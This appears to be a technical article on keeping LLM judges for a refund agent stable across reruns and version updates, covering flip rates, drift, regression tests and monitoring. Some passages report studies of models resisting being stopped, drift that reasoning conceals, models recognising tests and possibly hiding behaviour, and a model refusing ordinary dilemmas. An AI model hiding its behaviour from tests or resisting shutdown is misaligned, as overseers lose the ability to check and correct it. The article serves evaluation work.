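| Alias | The name | The version, whenever the provider moves the alias |
| Alias, with the version that the service reports stored beside each verdict | The name | The version, but the retailer can see the change in its log |
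| Provider's snapshot | The weights | Filters, serving software, and whether the provider still offers the version |
| Open weights on the retailer's own machines | The weights, and the serving software and hardware if the retailer leaves them alone | Rerun noise, and whatever the retailer changes itself |

With a snapshot, the retailer has to trust the provider to keep the weights the same, because customers cannot inspect the files. If the retailer uses open weights instead, it can hash its files and compare the result with the hash it recorded on the first day. The hashes will differ if even one number in the model has changed.

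Software between the retailer and the model can also alter a request. Huang put the same moral questions to Gemini 3 Flash directly and through a client program that added its own context. The model's leanings, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, differed by an average of 0.335 between the two routes. Huang left the answers obtained through the client out of the main results. Intermediaries were also the most likely explanation for the conflicting results of the GPT-4o judge experiment.

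### Ten runs of the same judge

The 6.4% flip rate mentioned at the start came from a small pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*. The main experiment ran four judges on Google's cloud platform with the randomness setting at zero and repeated every judgement ten times. None of the tasks involved moral judgement. In two tests, the judge decided whether a chatbot's answer was better than a fixed reference answer. In the third, it scored answers from 1 to 10, and a flip meant that two chatbots' scores on a question changed order between runs.

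| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard comparisons | Flip rate, AlpacaEval comparisons | Flip rate, MT-Bench scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Not completed | 14.7% |

Gemini, the study's main judge, gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which makes the overall disagreement rate 4.9%.

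A rate of 40% means the runs were substantially split in the typical unstable case. Suppose the retailer runs one late claim ten times, and the judge approves the rejection seven times and stops it three times. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and the verdicts differ in 7 × 3 = 21 of them, or 47%. If only one run had a different verdict from the rest, nine pairs would differ, or 20%. Only 26% of Gemini's unstable cases split that way. If a customer complains about a case that splits seven to three, staff can learn very little from one rerun about whether the original verdict was typical.

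Gemini's overall rankings were nevertheless stable. The same chatbots made up its top one, top three and top five in all ten runs, although two closely matched models lower down sometimes swapped places. A ranking pools hundreds of verdicts, so most of the noise averages out. The refund agent acts on each verdict separately, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging. Even with pooling, the noisier judges' rankings varied between runs. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs.

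Rerun noise also depends on the task. In Huang's moral dilemmas, Sonnet 4.5 repeated 98.8% of its answers after two weeks, even with the randomness setting at 1. One likely reason for this consistency is that Huang's models mostly replied with a single word or letter. The judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable* wrote an explanation first, so a small difference early in the text could lead to larger ones later. The retailer therefore has to measure the noise on its own refund steps.

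### Why zero randomness is not enough

*Pinned and Still Unstable* suggests three causes, all from earlier research, but does not test them. The first is that computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many requests the provider processes together. The second applies to models that send each piece of text through only a few of their sub-networks, because which ones they use can depend on other customers' requests in the same batch. The third is that the provider may spread requests over different kinds of hardware. Any of these could change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the explanation would then follow from that word.

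The study accessed its judge models through aliases, and used "pinned" to mean that the version reported by the service stayed the same throughout. The provider could still have changed the serving software without changing the reported version. The study also did not prevent the platform from returning stored answers to repeated requests. Stored answers would have lowered the flip rates and could partly explain why Haiku looks so steady.

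A model can fail to give a readable verdict even when its version is fixed. In a second pilot, about 24% of Gemini's replies had no readable verdict because the model kept generating text until it reached the length limit, probably by repeating itself. Its reasoning allowance, which was set to the minimum, may have contributed. The problem almost disappeared when the researcher required a fixed reply format with a separate field for the verdict.

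Lowering the randomness setting reduces the noise. In Sunkavalli's study of essay marking, the setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated marks, depending on the judge, and one judge gave the same marks every time at zero. The setting had little effect on how severely the judges marked, since no judge's average mark moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

A perfectly repeatable judge would still be sensitive to wording. Huang also tested Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model that typically gave identical readings when a question was repeated. Between equivalent questions, its leanings varied by 0.345, compared with 0.10 to 0.21 for the commercial models. If the retailer ran such a judge on its own machines, it could reproduce every verdict, but tidying up the prompt could still change many of them.

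### A rerun compared with a new version

*Pinned and Still Unstable* also measured how much changing the version adds to this noise. Among the 45 possible pairs of ten chatbots, rerunning Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard reversed the order of about two pairs on average, and moving from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 reversed about five. The two most different reruns of the noisiest judge differed on about seven pairs, so a rerun can change a ranking more than an update does.

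The comparison between versions pooled results over ten runs, which removed much of the noise. More runs would reduce the noise further but would not remove a lasting difference between the versions. The figure of five pairs is uncertain because about 13% of the chatbots' answers stopped at a length limit, and the two versions may have treated these unfinished answers differently.

Sonnet 4.6's average score was 7.64 out of 10, compared with 8.33 for Sonnet 4.5. In Sunkavalli's study, the update from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered essay marks by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. The mark for a single essay typically varied by about 43 points between runs, averaged over all the judges, but this adds only a point or two of uncertainty to the average over 977 essays. Pinning Sonnet 4.5 would have prevented the fall, but individual marks would still have varied between runs.

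Rerun noise also changed with the model version. Sonnet 4.6 changed its judgement between reruns less often than Sonnet 4.5 when comparing answers, but more often when scoring them. The retailer therefore cannot reuse the old judge's noise figure after an update.

### The same identifier weeks later

Huang's figure of 98.8% for Sonnet 4.5 comes from resending 920 moral prompts, word for word, to three models at a later date. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost as steady, with 97.5% agreement after four weeks, and the average leanings of both models moved by no more than 0.007. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answers much more often, but its average leaning moved by only 0.001. The changes went in both directions and cancelled out, as noise would, so there is no sign that its judgement drifted.

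Sonnet 4.6 was less steady. Over seven weeks, a measure of its preference for the option printed first fell by 0.091 under the same identifier, which Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. This also weakens Huang's earlier finding that maximum reasoning almost removed Sonnet 4.6's bias towards the last option, a change of 0.11. Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, so some of that change may have come from the later date rather than the reasoning.

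Sonnet 4.6 also began to refuse the two veterinary dilemmas between two rounds of data collection. With reasoning off or at low effort, it refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate them. With a fixed allowance of 8,000 tokens for reasoning, it refused none. Huang collected those answers in the same period as the refusals, and the model typically used only seven tokens of the allowance, so the setting made the difference rather than the reasoning itself.

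A retailer that pinned Sonnet 4.6 could therefore have stopped getting verdicts without changing anything, and might have got them back by changing a setting that looked irrelevant. A new or stricter filter could explain the refusals without any change to the weights, but it explains the shift in option preference less well, because a filter blocks answers instead of reordering them. The cause may lie in the serving software. Huang found that the amount of reasoning Sonnet 4.6 did was the least stable part of its behaviour, and this might have affected its choices as well.

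Sunkavalli's study of essay marking found no such drift, but over a much shorter period. Every judge marked 12 fixed essays at the start of data collection, when the day changed and at the end. Apart from one model that became unavailable, the judges showed no change large enough to stop the study. Twelve essays over so short a time cannot rule out a gradual change over seven weeks. (Sunkavalli also reports refuting "silent drift", but uses the term for a new version that changes severity while its agreement with human markers stays the same.)

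Faults in serving software can cause larger and more sudden changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests. In the researchers' own small test, Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suspected a change in infrastructure, but they ran each prompt only three to five times through Anthropic's website, so the failure could easily be due to chance.

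### When the provider withdraws the version

A snapshot is useful only while the provider offers it. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 when the provider classed it as a legacy model. The model had already marked the Portuguese essays but not the English ones, and the next round failed on all 12 check essays. The study could therefore compare Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 only in Portuguese. *Pinned and Still Unstable* was meant to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study.

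The retailer should therefore find out a snapshot's retirement date, and how much notice the provider gives, before building a system on it. Open weights avoid this problem, because nobody can withdraw files that the retailer has already downloaded.

A model can also fall out of use while it still works. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models across more than 108,000 citing papers, counting only papers that used a model to produce a result. Use typically rose, peaked and declined. It peaked after about four years for models released in 2019, and after about 18 months for those released in 2023. A model's lifespan, defined as the time its use stays above half its peak, was 23% shorter with each later year of release. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have less than half its lifespan (0.77³ ≈ 0.46).

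The method may exaggerate the trend. The estimates leave out models whose use was still rising at the end of 2025, so they include a recent model only if its use peaked early. Trišović reports that the result held when the analysis included only models that had reached a minimum age. The figures also describe which models scientists chose to use, not when providers retired them.

Someone who freezes a judge model is still affected when other people stop using it, since fewer people will then discover and publish its faults. Open weights offer little protection against this, because a model's year of release predicted its lifespan better than whether its weights were open did.

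### Whether to freeze a moral judge

The best reason to freeze a moral judge is that people affected by its verdicts can expect equal treatment. If two customers make the same late claim, one in March and one in September, a change of judge between those dates is a poor reason to refund only one of them. Freezing also lets staff query the version that made a decision when a customer complains, and it keeps the threshold suited to the judge the retailer chose it for.

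Even a frozen judge can treat identical cases differently, because its verdicts vary between runs. If it approves a step with probability 0.7, two customers in the same position get different verdicts 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Taking the majority of five runs reduces this to 27% but costs five times as much. If the judge is equally likely to approve or reject a step, a majority vote does not help. Sending close cases to staff is a better remedy. The retailer should also keep the original reply in case of a complaint, because a rerun may not reproduce it even on the same version.

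The main argument for updating is that a judge fixed at one version keeps making the same mistakes. Sonnet 4.5's strong tendency to answer "no" would have affected every close case that the retailer put to it as a yes-or-no question. Consistency is a weak defence if the judge treats every customer badly. A newer version may also be better at the task, as Gemma 4 was at scoring research proposals.

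The situations the judge has to assess will also change. The retailer may start selling subscriptions, or give its agent the power to close accounts. The agent may move to a new model that describes its steps differently. Trišović cites research by Singh and colleagues, who found that judges trained on the output of today's models transferred poorly to later ones. That research covered specially trained judges, but a prompted judge that suits one agent's style could have a similar weakness.

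Delaying an update only postpones the change, and its eventual size is hard to predict. Sunkavalli's essay marks rose with one Sonnet update and fell with the next, so a school that skipped Sonnet 4.5 would have seen a single fall of 88 points, smaller than the 133-point fall from 4.5 to 4.6. If both updates had moved marks in the same direction, skipping one would have produced a larger jump than either update alone.

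For the refund system, it is sensible to freeze the judge between planned reviews, but to bring the next review forward if staff find a clear error. If the judge approves sending a customer's money to somebody else's account, keeping its judgements consistent doesn't justify waiting for the planned review. If staff merely prefer the new version's judgements about whether to mention exceptions, they can decide what the policy should be before changing the judge. Chishti and colleagues similarly argue that, for software in general, the developer should decide when to adopt an update instead of following the provider's release date.

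### Running the old and new judges together

Before switching, the retailer can run both judges for a few weeks. The old judge still controls the agent, while the program also sends each step to the new judge and stores the new score without acting on it. Both judges score the same steps, so staff can review the ones where the judges' decisions differ.

Some of those differences will be noise. Suppose the old and new judges give different verdicts on 100 of 2,000 steps. If two runs of the old judge also differ on 80 of them, the update has probably changed few decisions. If the two runs differ on only ten, most of the 100 need another explanation. The retailer therefore has to run the old judge twice on at least a sample of the steps.

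A change in average severity takes few cases to detect when both versions judge the same ones, because each case serves as its own comparison. With 20 essays marked by both versions, Sunkavalli's test would have detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point fall from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, needed about 100 essays. If the difference between two versions' marks has a standard deviation of 47 points across essays, the lowest in the study, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 47/√20, or 10.5 points, so a 19-point fall is hard to tell from chance. With 100 essays, the standard error is 4.7 points, about a quarter of the fall.

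A trial like this roughly doubles the cost of judging, and it has to finish before the provider withdraws the old version. Before then, the retailer should also run the old judge several times on a fixed set of cases and keep every reply. A single stored verdict would not show whether the old judge reached it consistently or only about half the time, and nobody can rerun that judge after the withdrawal.

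## Regression tests for moral judgements

Regression testing means rerunning a fixed set of cases after a change to check whether the system behaves differently. For the refund judge, the cases are descriptions of refund steps, and the change may be a new model version, a reworded prompt or a different reasoning setting. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists instability under such changes as one of six kinds of risk to test for, alongside privacy leaks and harmful advice. In a regulated field such as clinical research, a company may have to notify its regulator if the behaviour changes a lot.

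### Choosing the cases

Suppose the retailer picks 200 refund steps. Eighty are clear, meaning two staff members, working separately, agreed on whether the agent may take them. About half of these should be steps it may not take, such as telling a customer that a refund has gone out when it hasn't. A changed verdict on a clear case is usually an error. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip, and counts such flips only among the answers the old version got right.

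Another 80 cases are borderline, because most changes occur in such cases. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited the Reddit conflict stories in their study, 54% of the verdicts that nobody was at fault changed, compared with 9% of the verdicts that blamed the other person. The retailer can look for borderline steps by running the old judge several times and picking those that score close to 6 or get different verdicts between runs.

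This method will miss some of the cases that an update changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that models with many near-even judgements flipped more often. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were decisive about the original scenarios and still often reversed their judgement when the researchers added emotional details or consequences. *No Universal Signal* found that no single measurement taken while a model answers could consistently predict which answers an update would spoil. The retailer therefore has to rerun all its cases, including those that look safe.

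The last 40 cases are a random sample of last month's steps. The retailer can use only these cases to estimate how often verdicts will change in real use, because it picked the others for being unusually clear or unusually close.

### Wordings, runs and records

Each case has five wordings, which state the same facts but vary in phrasing and point of view. In one batch, the judge scores every wording once, which takes 1,000 calls. The verdict on a case is "allow" if at least three of its five wordings score 6 or more, and "forbid" if at least three score below 6.

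The extra wordings make each verdict less dependent on phrasing, but the 1,000 answers to the 200 cases are not independent, because a judge that allows one wording of a step will probably allow the others. In Kaplan's study of drift, which used six wordings of most questions, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With a threefold increase, 1,000 answers would carry about as much information as 330 independent ones. Kaplan therefore treats the question, not the wording, as the unit of analysis.

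The retailer needs at least two batches from each version, so that it can compare each version with itself. That makes 4,000 calls. The audit that Zhang and Yang propose needs about 200 and can serve as a first check. No number of reruns is known to be enough in every case. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) repeated a non-moral task, in which models described the structure of prompts, until the results settled. Either 80 or 50 of the 98 combinations of prompt and model counted as stable, depending on how the researchers interpreted one tolerance setting.

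For each call, the log should contain the model identifier, the time, the full prompt, the reasoning setting, the amount of reasoning and the raw reply. Yang and colleagues would also record how the program extracted a verdict from the reply, and whether it used a default when it couldn't extract one. They found that making judges debate could change many decisions, but that without these records nobody could attribute the changes to the debate.

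The raw replies matter because the old version may soon disappear. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, four of the eight model services used had closed within ten weeks. Stored replies can also go out of date while the version is still available. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) sent identical moral prompts again after a month and found a difference in 2 of 41 comparisons, about what chance would produce. But in a separate check, one group of results for Gemini 3.5 Flash moved by 29 percentage points on identical prompts, and the researchers had to collect that model's answers again.

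The retailer should list a case separately if refusals or unreadable replies leave fewer than three wordings with the same verdict. Huang gives similar advice about the 1% to 2% of free-text answers that committed to neither course of action, saying that a working system should pass them to a person.

### Setting limits before the test

Before it sees any results, the retailer should decide which ones would stop an update, because people easily find excuses for a new model they want to use. Chishti and colleagues recommend a separate limit for each kind of risk, so a good average cannot make up for failing any one of them. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, including certain mandatory ones, return correctly formatted output every time, and commit no security violations.

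They say that they chose the limits in their own trial by intuition, and that how to set them properly is an open question. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for deciding how to deploy language models, offers a partial answer. An operator can weigh a failure that has a price, such as a refund paid by mistake, against other costs. For a failure without a price, such as a serious breach of privacy, the paper proposes a cap on its probability that no saving elsewhere can relax.

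### A worked example

Suppose both versions give a verdict on all 200 cases, with these results:

| | New version allows | New version forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Old version allows | 101 | 19 |
| Old version forbids | 5 | 75 |

The verdict differs on 24 of the 200 cases, a flip rate of 12%. Of these, 19 change from allowed to not allowed and 5 change the other way. The number of allowed steps therefore falls from 120 (60%) to 106 (53%), a net change of 7 percentage points.

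The old version's second batch differs from its first on 4 cases (2%), and the new version's on 6 (3%). These rates average 2.5%, which leaves 9.5 percentage points of the 12% that rerun noise does not explain.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether the changes lean in one direction. It ignores the 176 cases on which the versions agree. If the update had no overall lean, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the 24 would split roughly evenly. With b flips from allow to forbid and c flips from forbid to allow, the statistic is

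(b − c)² / (b + c) = (19 − 5)² / 24 = 14² / 24 ≈ 8.2

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and one of 8.2 or more about 0.4% of the time. These figures are approximate, and with so few flips an exact calculation is safer. It gives about 0.7%, the chance that 24 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 19 to 5. By either calculation, the new judge is very probably stricter on cases like these.

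If the flips had split 12 to 12, McNemar's test statistic would have been zero, so the retailer also needs the flip rate.

It should also know how small a change the test could have missed. The standard error of the net change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(24 − 196/200) / 200 ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. Kaplan's rule is that a test detects a change of 2.8 standard errors 80% of the time. Here that is 6.7 points, so even a real shift of 7 points would escape a test like this almost one time in five. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many cases.

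The retailer can now compare the results with its limits:

| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases the judge should forbid but now allows | 0 | 1 |
| Flip rate above rerun noise | 5 points | 9.5 points |
| Net change in allowed steps | 5 points either way | 7 points down |
| Cases with no verdict from the new version | 2 | 0 |

Of the 24 flips, 17 are on borderline cases, four on the random sample and three on clear cases. One of those three is serious, because the new judge lets the agent tell a customer that a refund has gone out when it hasn't. This flip barely affects the averages, but it is enough to stop the update if it recurs on further runs. If the new judge had exceeded only the limit on the net change, the retailer could have reset its threshold and repeated the test on cases it had not used to choose the new one.

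The verdict flipped in four of the 40 random cases, which suggests that about 10% of live verdicts would change. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 23%.

### When nothing changes

If none of the 200 verdicts had changed, the retailer still could not conclude that the two versions were the same. Suppose the true flip rate is p and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no flips is then (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

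p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

so a true rate of up to about 1.5% is compatible with a perfect result, at the usual 95% confidence. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases. A retailer whose agent takes 5,000 steps a month could still see 75 changed verdicts, and to bring the limit down to 0.1% it would need about 3,000 cases.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the steps the judge will see. Only 40 of the retailer's cases were drawn at random, and finding no flips among those 40 would still be consistent with a true flip rate as high as about 7%. Even a very large sample can be less informative than its size suggests. Huang's two classifiers never gave opposite verdicts on the same answer across 22,471 free-text answers, which implies an upper limit of 0.02%. But that limit assumes the answers are independent, and they came from no more than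 20 dilemmas.

### Checking that the test can detect a change

A test may also find no change because it is too insensitive to detect one. In October 2026 Kaplan proposed checking a drift test the way a laboratory checks its scales, by weighing the same object twice and then weighing something of known weight. The test measured models' own behaviour rather than their judgements of others. Its questions covered whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs, accepts being stopped, and refuses harmful requests.

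To check whether results were repeatable, Kaplan put every question to each of 40 model setups in two rounds. On the questions about self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points, with no overall shift in either direction. The difference was statistically significant for two of the 40 setups, the number expected by chance.

To create a known change, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. Kaplan compared each result with the same model fine-tuned on correct answers only, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

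Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift the test could detect. For Qwen with reasoning on, the limit was about 3 points on self-interest. For Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, it was 6.5 to 11 points, because their answers varied more. The model that scored the answers contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, so adding questions would improve precision far more than finding a better scorer.

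The most important finding for anyone testing a judge came from Qwen, which can answer with or without reasoning first. The table shows the percentage-point change in its share of acceptable answers on self-interest.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 (could be chance) |
| 50% | −0.9 (could be chance) | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 (could be chance) | −30.4 |
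| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Qwen looked unchanged when it reasoned, even after training on data in which three quarters of the answers were harmful. Kaplan ruled out a drift of more than about 3 points with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the same weights gave acceptable answers less often, by 30 points. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the drift, reducing it from 21 points to 5.

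Kaplan found no sign that the model was concealing bad intentions, since its reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots may also have hidden some of the drift, which suggests that the content of the reasoning is only part of the explanation.

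Kaplan did not test any provider's update, and larger models may behave differently. Still, a retailer whose judge normally reasons before answering should also test it with direct answers, because somebody may later shorten the reasoning to save money. A test with full reasoning will miss a change that affects only direct answers.

Kaplan's first trial run also supports setting separate limits for each kind of case. The fully harmful fine-tuning had no detectable effect on the average across seven types of behaviour, but acceptable answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points.

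The retailer can check its own test without any fine-tuning. It can tell the old judge to choose the lower score when in doubt, rerun the 200 cases, and see whether the test detects the stricter judge.

### Testing every release

All this work raises the question of whether a small update needs a full test. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well scores from one model generation carry over to the next. It tested 12 open-weight models, three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points between generations. The paper estimates that chance alone would have produced a change of about 2.2 points. This estimate is only approximate because it treats the results as independent, although they share questions and models.

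Of the changes, 47.5% were declines. For example, the truthfulness score fell from 51.3% to 24.7% between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. These are net changes, so the share of answers that changed could be much larger.

Only one of the five benchmarks was close to its standard form. Fan and colleagues adapted the other four, and for two of those they derived the "correct" answers by rule from existing labels. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how safe or fair any of the models is. Some generations also differed in size, but scores still changed by an average of 7.7 points between generations of the same size. None of the models was commercial or had more than 12 billion weights. The study is good evidence that a score for one version should not be used for the next, but weaker evidence of how much a commercial judge's scores will change.

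### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

A test at each release cannot detect a change that the provider never announces. Suppose the average score the judge gives the agent's steps falls from 7.4 to 6.9 over a week. The agent may be behaving worse, or the judge may have become stricter. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes a way to tell these two explanations apart while the system is running. Li tested it on quality scores for chatbot answers and summaries, not on moral verdicts.

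The method uses an anchor set that people have already scored, and works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor.
2. During monitoring, the program regularly picks one anchor at random, for example after every five ordinary cases, and has the current judge score it again.
3. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the program calculates g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2. It compares g with q, the average of g for the original judge over all the anchors.
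4. It updates two running totals, which both start at 1. It multiplies one by 1 + λ(q − g), which tends to grow if the judge has become harsher, and the other by 1 + λ(g − q), which tends to grow if the judge has become more lenient.
5. If either total reaches a set threshold, the program reports that the judge has changed.

Each total works like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the judge has changed, with λ as the size of the bet. The program may adjust λ using only earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the game is fair and the expected multiplier is 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair game ever multiplies the starting stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. With two totals and a threshold of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 10%.

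Suppose the refund judge used to match the staff's scores on average, so q = 0.5, and then starts scoring 2 points lower out of 10. The average g falls to 0.4. If every anchor gave exactly that value and λ were 1, each anchor would multiply the first total by 1.1. The total would pass 20 after 32 anchors, which is 160 ordinary steps if there is one anchor for every five ordinary steps.

A change in the system cannot set off this alarm, because the anchors never change. A separate process, built on the same betting principle, monitors the ordinary scores for a fall. A harsher judge lowers these scores too, and may set off the system alarm before the anchor alarm. When the system alarm sounds, the program waits for a set number of further cases, called the guard window. If the anchor alarm has sounded by the end of the window, the program attributes the fall to the judge, and otherwise to the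 system.

Li simulated streams of 1,200 cases in which the change came after the first 300. The program rescored one of the 200 anchors after every five cases, and the guard window was 300 cases. The table shows how often the method correctly attributed the change to the judge.

| Change to the judge | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
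| Same model with a stricter prompt | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The program raised no alarm for the ten replacements it missed on summaries. In the other ten failures, it wrongly identified the system as the cause. Li calls the replacement of Pro by Flash a version bump, but it is a switch between two product lines. The switch also made the judge slightly more lenient overall. Because the system alarm responds only to falling scores, this change was unlikely to make the program identify the system as the cause, so the stricter prompt is a better test of whether it makes that mistake.

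The method raised a false alarm in 2 of the 60 streams where nothing changed. A common alternative is to apply an ordinary significance test to the most recent anchor scores each time a new one arrives. This raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams for chatbot answers and 67% for summaries, because each run of a test with a 5% error rate adds another chance of a false alarm.

The results depend on having enough anchors. With only 50, rescored one at a time after every 20 cases, the program wrongly blamed the system for 48 of 60 simulated changes to the judge. The method is also slow. Half of the alarms for the replaced model came more than about 500 cases after the change. By then, a new refund judge could have decided many customers' claims.

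If the judge and the system both change, the program reports only the change in the judge. This happened in half of the runs with the stricter prompt, and Li counts those reports as correct. So after any alarm about the judge, the retailer should also check the agent, once it has a judge it trusts.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that q is exact. If the judge's scores vary between runs, scoring each anchor once only estimates q, and a small error could eventually cause a false alarm in a system that runs for years. Scoring the anchors several times at the start would reduce this risk.

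Contested moral cases can serve as anchors because the program measures only the change in the judge's own scores. Each anchor's human score is fixed, so it cancels out when the program compares the judge's current average gap from the human scores with its average gap at the start.

Because the method tracks averages, it can miss a judge that becomes more lenient towards late claimants and harsher by the same amount towards customers who have lost their receipts.

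### Objections to a fixed set of cases

Published cases may end up in a model's training data. A new version might repeat a familiar answer on those cases but judge unfamiliar ones differently, so the test would understate the change. Fan and colleagues did not check their benchmarks for this problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reduced the risk by using only Reddit posts from early 2025. The retailer's own records are safer if its contract stops the provider from training on them.

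Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. If 3% of verdicts change on the permanent set and 12% on the fresh one, the permanent cases may have leaked, or the fresh cases may be harder. The retailer has to run the fresh cases on the old version before the provider withdraws it.

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently. Two models rated Kaplan's questions about 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. But answers to the most test-like questions drifted no more or less than answers to the rest, and there was no drift in the setup where the model most often mentioned being tested. Kaplan points out that this does not rule out a model that hides its behaviour on purpose. With a refund judge, the retailer has a partial defence that a chatbot test lacks. It can mix old steps in with live ones, using the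 same format and updated dates, so that the judge has little to tell them apart by.

Rare cases are harder to test. If one refund step in 1,000 involves a threat of suicide, a random sample of 200 steps has an 82% chance of including none. The retailer has to add such cases deliberately, writing some itself if necessary, and report their results separately, because an average over many harmless successes would hide a few serious failures. Abbas and colleagues would also apply the limits to each affected group, since a judge can meet them overall but not for customers who write in a second language, for example. No set of cases will cover a situation that nobody has thought of, so staff still need to review some live verdicts.

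The last objection is that a flip doesn't show which verdict was right. Abbas and colleagues accept this, and use changed outcomes only to find cases for someone to inspect. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) also separates consistency from correctness, in models trained to argue about moral questions. It measures consistency by whether a verdict stays the same when the options are reordered, and validity partly by whether the verdict holds when a user supplies slanted premises. The trained models became more decisive but easier to sway, so a test of consistency alone would have made them look better than they were.

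With 24 flips, the retailer's staff can review every one. They should see the two verdicts in random order, without knowing which version gave which, so that they don't favour the newer model. Suppose they prefer the new verdict on 15 cases and the old one on 4, and cannot agree about the other 5. The new judge is then probably better on the cases where the two differ, but it still lets the agent lie about a refund. The retailer could have the program check the payment record before the agent tells a customer that a refund has gone out, and then test the new judge again with that check in place. The retailer also needs to decide its policy on the five disputed cases, whichever judge it uses.
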